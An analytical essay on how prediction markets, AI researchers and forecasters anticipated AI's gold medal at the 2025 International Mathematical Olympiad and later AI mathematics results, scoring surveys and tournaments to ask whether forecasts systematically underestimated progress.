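The Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no" on 29 July. One trader objected that researchers had just reported solving five of the problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and that an independent test of public models had found none close to gold. Anyone who knows the solutions can steer a model towards them, even unintentionally. The creator offered to pay "yes" bettors double their missed winnings if the same prompts also produced gold or near-gold with these models in 2026. Before the contest, another trader had sold "yes" shares because a laboratory might reach gold with a model it would take months to release, and OpenAI then announced something similar.

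Polymarket, a real-money site, had the strictest wording. Its contract was on whether "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025, but it was to be settled using two sources, the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The Grand Challenge required an open-source system that produced formal proofs, and the 2025 systems met neither condition. The AIMO Prize offered $5 million to the first AI to reach gold standard in a competition it had approved, and the results the two companies announced did not come from one.

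According to Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, 929 people traded about $1 million on this contract. In the last trades "no" cost 99.9 cents and "yes" cost 0.1 cents, so the contract almost certainly settled as "no", although the listing does not show the formal ruling. A trader who correctly predicted that an AI would solve five of the six problems and held "yes" to the end would have lost the whole stake. In November 2025 Polymarket opened *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* with the same wording and two sources, and after the 2026 olympiad its price was still only about 15% to 22%.

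## How the gold medal was received in 2025 and since

At the July 2025 olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. Both used large language models that read the official problem statements and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. OpenAI said it had done very little work specifically for the olympiad. Google DeepMind gave its model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about olympiad problems.

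Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's solutions and had to agree on every score. Google DeepMind had its solutions graded by the IMO's coordinators, the mathematicians who mark the students' work. Demis Hassabis said that the coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the result, as Willison reported, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points.

Some coordinators disliked the word "officially". In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of that year's graders called such claims "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators for their opinion is not the same as marking through the IMO's channels. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, another described representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to judge proofs on the spot. When coordinators mark a student's work, they follow a confidential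 marking scheme, hear from the student's team leader and consult each other to keep the marks consistent.

Either company would have got silver with one point fewer, but both published their proofs, so others could check them. One reader of the coordinator's post checked both companies' answers to three of the five problems and thought they would most likely get full marks.

### What OpenAI's researchers had expected

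Noam Brown, one of three researchers on OpenAI's core team, wrote in his announcement that people at a leading laboratory usually know what AI can do months before anyone else, but that this result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

The team gave more detail soon afterwards in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Alexander Wei recalled that Brown asked him in his first week at the company when a model would win gold, and that he thought 2025 was "really unlikely". The ideas behind the new model came together about six months before the contest, and the final push lasted only a couple of months. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, said that a month or two before the contest they still had to improve quite a bit.

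Brown also described a conversation about two months before the contest in which he was willing to bet on gold. His colleague would gladly have taken the other side at two-to-one odds, but didn't want to bet against his own company's team. Those odds imply that the colleague gave OpenAI's model less than a one-in-three chance, so by Brown's account, gold carried at least 1.6 bits of surprise for the colleague. It carried about one bit for the Manifold traders, but they were betting on whether any AI would win gold, not just OpenAI's.

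These are all recollections, and OpenAI had an interest in presenting the result as a breakthrough. But Wei said that by the day itself the team felt it had "a strong shot", although gold was not certain, and he didn't claim to have been astonished. So the people at OpenAI who weren't working on the model seem to have been the most surprised.

### "Not an update for anyone paying attention"

Other people said within days that they weren't surprised. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* collects many of these reactions. Elon Musk called the result a notable milestone but "already borderline trivial for AI", though his company's latest model, Grok 4, had scored only 11.9% on the same problems. Yuchen Jin thought the gold medals were "not surprising if you remember AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol". That is a weak argument, because AlphaGo's win nine years earlier gave no indication of when a language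 model would learn to write proofs.

On LessWrong, Cole Wyeth wrote that a gold medal was "obviously going to happen" and therefore "not an update for anyone paying attention". Garrett Baker replied that expecting something to happen eventually is very different from expecting it in a particular month and from a particular company. Baker had been fairly confident that Google DeepMind would get there first, and considered OpenAI's announcement a large update. Baker also objected to the phrase "anyone paying attention", saying it only serves to belittle people who change their minds when they see new evidence.

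In the same discussion, Wyeth's critics pointed out that the Manifold market had been at about 40% just before the announcement. Wyeth answered that it had been around 85% earlier in the year, but conceded that many people had evidently not expected gold within the next few months. The traders had been following the question, some of them for years.

Wyeth had a better defence than most people who claim foresight, having bet on gold in this market and made a small profit in play money. Wyeth remembered buying at about 20%. The price was near that level before DeepMind's silver-medal score in July 2024, so the purchase was probably at least a year old. Anyone can check this in Manifold's trade records. But buying at 20% shows only that Wyeth thought the chance was higher than 20%, not that Wyeth thought gold was "obviously going to happen".

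Wyeth also explained why the date didn't matter much to him. He had expected language models to be able to solve hard problems with routine techniques, and doubted that they would invent new mathematical concepts. If existing methods could solve olympiad problems, the date depended mostly on how hard companies tried. The argument is sound, because an event can be surprising without favoring one theory over another. If an optimist and a pessimist about language models had both given gold in 2025 a 45% chance, the result would carry 1.2 bits of surprise for each of them but would give an observer no reason to trust one more than the other.

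Another participant, cdt, thought it had been reasonable to expect gold from a specialised system like AlphaProof, but that people should not confuse that forecast with a forecast of gold from a general language model. Most of the forecasts on record, including the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, covered both, so someone who bet on gold because of AlphaProof won for a reason they hadn't foreseen.

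### Epoch AI's forecast and review

Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI did separate the two. Shortly before the contest, he published forecasts on the group's website and explained what he thought each possible result would show.

Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result for it. Nearly all of that 70% came from scenarios in which few of the problems needed creativity and AlphaProof could grind through the rest. In 2024 it had solved the hardest problem with a long, tedious case analysis that no human would want to read. Burnham wrote that even a gold medal from AlphaProof "might tell us nothing". Gold or silver for a language model would mean that such models were getting better at proofs, but he thought that would have limited significance too. A creative solution would really have impressed him.

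| Burnham's forecast | Chance given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold, if Google publishes a result for it | 70% | Google announced a result for Deep Think instead |
| A language model solves three problems, enough for bronze or silver | 60% | Two models solved five |
| A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% | Two models solved problem 3 |

To solve five of the six problems, a model had to solve at least one of problems 3 and 6. Burnham had therefore given at most a 5% chance to a language model solving five, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that result within three days. His surprise was at least 4.3 bits, about as much as AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol gave the superforecaster who had put its chance at 5%.

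Right after OpenAI's announcement, Burnham wrote that he was "pretty happy" with how his predictions were holding up, but he also said of language models' improvement at proofs, "I didn't expect that so soon". He called the result clear progress, but not too surprising.

On 7 August he published a longer review with Epoch AI, concluding that the contest had provided little evidence about AI's progress, mainly because of bad luck with the problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates olympiad problems on a difficulty scale where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". Chen rated five of the 2025 problems at 25 or below, for only the second time since 2000, and the sixth at 50. The contest could therefore show only that the models' ability lay somewhere between 25 and 50 on this scale.

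More than 15% of contestants solved problem 3 in 2025, a higher share than in any of the previous ten years. Burnham had effectively used "problem 3 or 6" to mean "a hard problem", but problem 3 wasn't hard that year.

That is a reasonable excuse, but he made it after the contest. Beforehand, he had written that solving problem 3 or 6 would be at least "a leap forward" in language models' ability to write proofs. In August he described solving all five as "only incremental progress", and he didn't revisit his 5% forecast.

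He did have evidence that the ability was not new. In May, Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad that Chen rates at 30, harder than any of the five. Independent testers also gave the 2025 IMO problems to models that were already public, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in at least one of four attempts and came fairly close on two others. But for each attempt, the testers had the model write 32 answers and choose the best. No public model solved problem 1, the easiest for humans.

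Burnham thought the real achievement was reliability. The companies' models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a gap, in a field where answers can't be checked automatically. That may be a bigger advance than "incremental" suggests, because a model that can sometimes solve a medium problem is still far from winning gold. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of five problems, and the chances are independent, it solves all five only about 3% of the time. With a 95% chance on each, that rises to 77%.

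The 70% forecast for AlphaProof cannot be scored directly. But the company Harmonic, whose model writes formal proofs as AlphaProof does, announced that it had solved the same five problems, so Burnham was probably right that a specialised system could win gold in 2025.

His judgment that gold might mean little is more credible than the same remark from someone who first made it afterwards, because he set his standard before the contest and couldn't have invented it to play down the result. But he had applied the harshest version of that standard to AlphaProof. Readers can also check his written forecasts, unlike an unrecorded "I expected this", and see that he didn't foresee a general language model winning gold.

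### What mathematicians said

Most mathematicians who urged caution asked whether the companies had really matched the students and whether winning gold would help with research. They did not claim to have expected the result.

Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, compared the AI systems to a team of students whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form or let them work together. The leader might also submit only the best of six answers or, if the team does badly, withdraw it without telling anyone. Students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could win gold with some of these changes. Tao said he would not comment on any AI result if the company had not disclosed its methods in advance.

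Several of these changes were relevant in 2025. OpenAI's team said on the podcast that its system did a lot of parallel computing, with several agents working at once, and Google DeepMind's model explored several solutions simultaneously. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar said that the IMO could not check how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Tao's objection weakens comparisons of the models with students or with each other. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the surprise, since people who forecast a low chance of gold knew that companies could use as much computing power as they liked within the time limit.

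Kevin Buzzard doubted that machines able to solve IMO problems would be useful for research. He recalled arriving at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there. He called it "a big open question" whether AI would progress from school techniques to modern research. Daniel Litt said it was obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon, but he thought it pretty likely that AI would overcome many or all of the obstacles to research within his career.

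People could hold these opinions about the result's importance whether or not it surprised them. David White, who considers himself a professional mathematician, wrote that gold "isn't news, exactly". AI agents had been completing steadily longer tasks, and the trend suggested that by about then they would be able to solve problems that take people an hour and a half. Yet he described the result as "a gut punch", because much of his life was built on being good at mathematics. Burnham thought the result showed little, although a language model had solved more problems than he expected.

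Newspapers played the result down in a third way, by stressing that some students had beaten the AI models. The news agency AFP's first report, published by SpaceDaily as *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), led with the five students who had scored full marks, which neither AI model had done.

### Perfect scores in 2026

Students lost that advantage at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, where two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), reported that their models had scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, another AFP report, describes stricter arrangements than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that it had allowed no human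 intervention and that the organisers had graded its proofs.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored a perfect 42. The test was informal, but it suggests that perfect scores were no longer unusual for the best models.

Forecasters had considered a perfect score more likely than not. In February 2026, Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* stood at 62%, and one trader remarked that it had been between 60% and 70% for a year. If the trader was right, the probability was already that high some months before any AI had won gold. At 62%, a perfect score in 2026 carried 0.7 bits of surprise, less than gold had carried on the same site just before the 2025 contest.

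The comments under that market were less reliable than its price. Automated accounts that traded there got the earlier results wrong repeatedly. One described DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 as gold, and another called the score "near-perfect".

An open-source model seemed less likely to get a perfect score. In August 2025, Manifold's market *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?* stood at 46%, though only ten people had traded. Xiaohongshu said after the contest that it would publish its model "in the near future", so its score would count only if the model didn't have to be open at the time of the contest.

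In July 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the gold medal might come to look like a "moon-landing moment" for AI. By 2026 it sounded like a modest achievement. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, introduced it with the sentence "Earlier attempts by AI have scored fairly well." This is accurate, since the 2025 score was 35 out of 42, but it leaves out that many people had thought gold unlikely.

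### How predictions about research turned out

Between the two olympiads, AI also moved from contest problems to research. In June 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. The following month, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, and others had verified the result by the next morning.

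Hsu's forecast looks good in retrospect. In July 2025 she wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems and contributing to original research by the next year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a bolder prediction that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. The psychologist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* Whether Schmidt was right depends on what a mathematician has to do, but Marcus's dismissal was much too strong, because a year later AI was settling questions that had defeated world-class mathematicians.

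Wei was again too pessimistic about his own field. The podcast's host asked him whether AI would be solving Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, by the following summer. He answered that they were "still very far away". That was just about right for the following summer, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

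Wei had reasoned that an olympiad problem takes a brilliant student an hour and a half, that a research breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours, and that Millennium problems have occupied whole fields for lifetimes. He thought AI still had to progress from problems that take people an hour and a half to ones that take tens or hundreds of thousands of hours. According to Live Science, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, or about 880,000 agent-hours. Agent-hours are not equivalent to human hours, but Wei seems to have been less wrong about how much thinking was needed than about how soon a company could supply it by running many agents at once.

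At least one outsider, the blogger L Rudolf L, had imagined something close to this before the olympiad gold medal. In a scenario published in February 2025, Google DeepMind solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 or 2026, almost entirely with AI and a huge amount of computing power. The blogger named the wrong company and gave no probability.

Other people's later statements were consistent with their earlier ones. In July 2025 Brown thought AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reported that, after a series of AI results in mathematics in August 2026, he said "We still haven't solved math" and pointed out that OpenAI's model was not building new branches of the subject.

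In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, a task for which Buzzard held a five-year grant. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard compiled the code himself and said that we learned nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the new proof doesn't contradict his doubts of 2025. But the Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results show that AI did progress to research, which he had left as an open question.

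In July 2025, Litt said that a proof of his example, the Riemann hypothesis, was not clearly on the horizon. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

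Mathematicians looking for a turning point now have more dramatic events to choose from. In September 2026, Scientific American quoted Tristan Buckmaster comparing the Navier–Stokes result, rather than the olympiad, to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The later proofs don't show that the traders who gave gold about even odds in July 2025 should have been more confident. Five school-contest problems look like an early and inevitable step next to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the traders couldn't have known what would follow.

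## Whether these three results were picked because they surprised

People still talk about AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the olympiad gold medal partly because each of them surprised somebody. That makes them a biased sample for judging how well people forecast AI progress. Milestones that AI reached in the expected year get less attention, and few people remember the ones that it was supposed to reach and didn't. One little-known error of this kind came in 2019, when Metaculus forecasters expected too high a SuperGLUE score.

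A fairer test takes questions written before anyone knew the outcomes and scores all of them. Some selection remains, because the question writers still choose what to ask about, but they can't choose based on what later surprised people.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

The best-known list of this kind comes from a survey in May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers, 21% of the authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and at least 24 randomly chosen respondents considered each one.

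Some respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while others gave its chance of happening by certain years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Scott Alexander worked out when AI had reached each milestone. The table compares his dates with the survey's published medians for five tasks.

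| Task | Median date in the 2016 survey | When AI did it, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by June 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by June 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | 2023 |

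Respondents were much further off on advanced mathematics. They expected AI to match the best contestants in the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, in about 2050. Their date for an AI that could choose its own theorems and routinely prove ones worthy of the top journals was 2059. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems solved dozens of open problems in the last few months of 2026, some alone and some with people. It is debatable whether AI chooses its own theorems well enough to satisfy the survey's wording, but it could prove them about three decades earlier than respondents expected.

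### Were the experts "just right"?

Alexander first judged that the researchers had got it "just right". By his count, they had dated six milestones too early and six too late. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range of dates they had been 90% sure of. The school essay impressed him most, which he said they had predicted for 2023, the year it happened.

But the published median for the essay was 2026. By Alexander's dates, AI reached at least eight milestones a year or more before their published medians, while four were overdue. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment, so neither set of medians is simply the correct one. The grading is also uncertain, since Alexander's first table counts human-level transcription of speech as achieved and his second doesn't.

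The year of scoring also matters, because in 2023 a milestone that respondents had predicted for 2026 could already have arrived early but couldn't yet be late.

The answers also varied with the wording of the question and where respondents had studied. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked the others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is logically similar, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance within 122 years. On the first question, people asked for a year gave waits about 30% shorter than people asked for a probability. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected that milestone in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Respondents' seniority and citation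 counts made no clear difference.

A repeat of the survey in summer 2022 changed Alexander's mind about the experts. By the time he wrote, AI had reached nine of the survey's milestones, all earlier than the new respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. AI had already reached three of them when the respondents answered. For instance, a program had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the respondents expected that to happen in 2027.

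Respondents may have assumed that a task on the survey couldn't have been done yet, so Alexander also looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the real order.

His explanation is that people without a worked-out view choose a distance that sounds reasonable. They give an easy task about three years, a harder one five to ten, and a very hard one fifty, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later. If a task takes six years from the first survey, people who habitually answer "six years" will be right in that survey and too late in the second. The good results from 2016 may therefore have been partly luck.

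Mathematics doesn't fit this explanation. In Alexander's figures, the expected date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for research-level theorems from 2066 to 2037. So these researchers had changed their minds about mathematics before ChatGPT existed. But the superforecasters in the tournament that began the same summer didn't expect olympiad gold until 2035.

### How the researchers' dates moved

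*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a separate survey from late 2019, a few months before GPT-3. Researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016, although they expected several near-term milestones earlier than before.

The big change came after ChatGPT. In October 2023 Katja Grace's group put nearly the same questions to 2,778 researchers, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes. The date for human-level AI was now 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the date for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier in a little over one year, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116. The dates from the two wordings were still 69 years apart, so the direction of the change is better evidence than either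 date.

A continuously updated forecast can show which events changed people's minds, including events that never became famous. Alexander followed one of Metaculus' most popular questions, on when a fairly general AI would exist. The crowd's predicted date started at 2055, dropped to 2033 after GPT-3, and then drifted later. It became much earlier around April 2022, when Google published a larger language model called PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 shocked the public far more but hardly affected the forecast.

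This is some evidence that GPT-3 surprised forecasters at the time and isn't on the list only because of what followed. It isn't strong evidence, because the crowd later added back about fifteen of those years for no obvious reason. Alexander took this to mean that the crowd had overreacted to GPT-3.

### Tournaments and yearly surveys

Forecasters who had to predict specific numbers sometimes guessed too high and sometimes too low. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the forecasts on 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Taken together, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value.

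Those results would fit a field that improves quickly on tests but affects the world slowly, but Prieto doubted some of the measures. The computing questions were partly about supercomputers used mostly for simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions were also due to be resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

The AI Digest survey for 2025 is a cleaner test, because everyone answered about the same one-year period. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, so some people forecast before the announcement and some after. The table shows results that Epoch AI reported for benchmarks, revenue and public concern. It leaves out FrontierMath, where the forecast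 was almost exact, and four questions about OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks.

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
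| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks, but their revenue forecasts were far too low. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure. But tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

These respondents were not typical of AI researchers. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this after 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it sooner. Some of the best forecasters overestimated progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th, did worst on SWE-bench Verified because his forecast was too high.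 Two of his colleagues made the same kind of mistake on RE-Bench.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a broader group, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which includes 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and another quarter said 81% or more. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about a year later. Measured against the 60% forecast, that outcome carries only 0.7 bits of surprise. But if the chance is spread evenly over the years to 2040, it is roughly 6% a year, and a solution within the first year carries about 4 bits.

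In spring 2026 the panel also forecast AI's "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of an expert's work, that it completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

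Superforecasters no longer seem to be the more cautious group. They expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's long-run importance about twice as much as the experts had.

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He used figures from his March 2025 article, forecasts he and others made on the institute's panel, and public statements by the heads of AI companies. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

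His clearest example is FrontierMath. In August 2025 Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His 2026 figure was higher than most of the panel expected, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average forecast. Models reached 53% a year before then.

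The FrontierMath error looks avoidable given the AI Digest forecasts. By January 2025 the forecasters' median was already 40% for the end of that year. Seven months later Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, gave a lower number for a date a year further away.

Todd gives two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who adds two points instead, and predicts a rise from 10% to only 12%, will forecast far too little progress. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

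Some things moved no faster than people expected. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high.

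One weakness of Todd's method is that he scored his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss. Another is that he scored them in October, although many were for the end of December. An early count finds more forecasts that were too slow than too fast. This can't explain a gap between 32% and 94%, but it could affect his overall conclusion.

According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers also answered a new round of Grace's survey in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, so the Navier–Stokes result was a surprise of 3.8 bits for him.

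### Predictions that came too soon

A list chosen to show that AI is overhyped could be as misleading as a list of surprises. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as wrong: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only prediction it marked as correct was that AI would win olympiad gold.

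Bold predictions attract attention, so we can learn little about forecasters in general from this list. It does fit Todd's view that company leaders tend to predict things too early. His rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to eighteen months. If that is right, an executive could be wrong about nearly every date and still give a better picture of the next two years than a superforecaster.

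The same is true of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so it was too fast overall but closer than most forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

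In November 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters, who were among the most aggressive anywhere, reported that they thought they had erred in the other direction, by being too cautious. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this acceleration "very unexpected" and calculated that it was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The five months are uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

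### Which way the errors lean

Forecasts from before about 2021 show no sign of underestimating AI progress. Prieto cites a July 2021 review of 64 Metaculus questions on AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. He also found no bias in the forecasts on 34 questions from late 2019 and early 2020, just before GPT-3.

Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. This was true of Steinhardt's contest, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the benchmark questions Prieto scored, and the panel's forecasts of 2025 and 2026. The main exception is the AI Digest survey, whose respondents followed the field unusually closely and were forecasting only a year ahead.

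Forecasts about the wider world were not consistently too high or too low. People underestimated revenue, overestimated public concern and the number of research papers, and were about right on GDP and jobs. Physical tasks such as folding laundry took longer than the researchers expected in 2016.

The objection about selection therefore applies more to some of the three results than to others. Nobody has found a scored set of AI forecasts from before January 2016, so we can't tell whether forecasters before AlphaGo were usually too cautious or were wrong only about Go. When GPT-3 appeared, forecasters did not generally expect too little progress, and picking a different language-model milestone from that year, such as the SuperGLUE score, would have shown them to be too optimistic.

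The olympiad gold medal is different, because most forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress on nearly every mathematical question they answered in those years. Picking the MATH benchmark, FrontierMath or the first Millennium Prize problem instead would have revealed a similar error. But these questions all depend on much the same ability, so the errors are closer to one large mistake about mathematics than to several independent ones.
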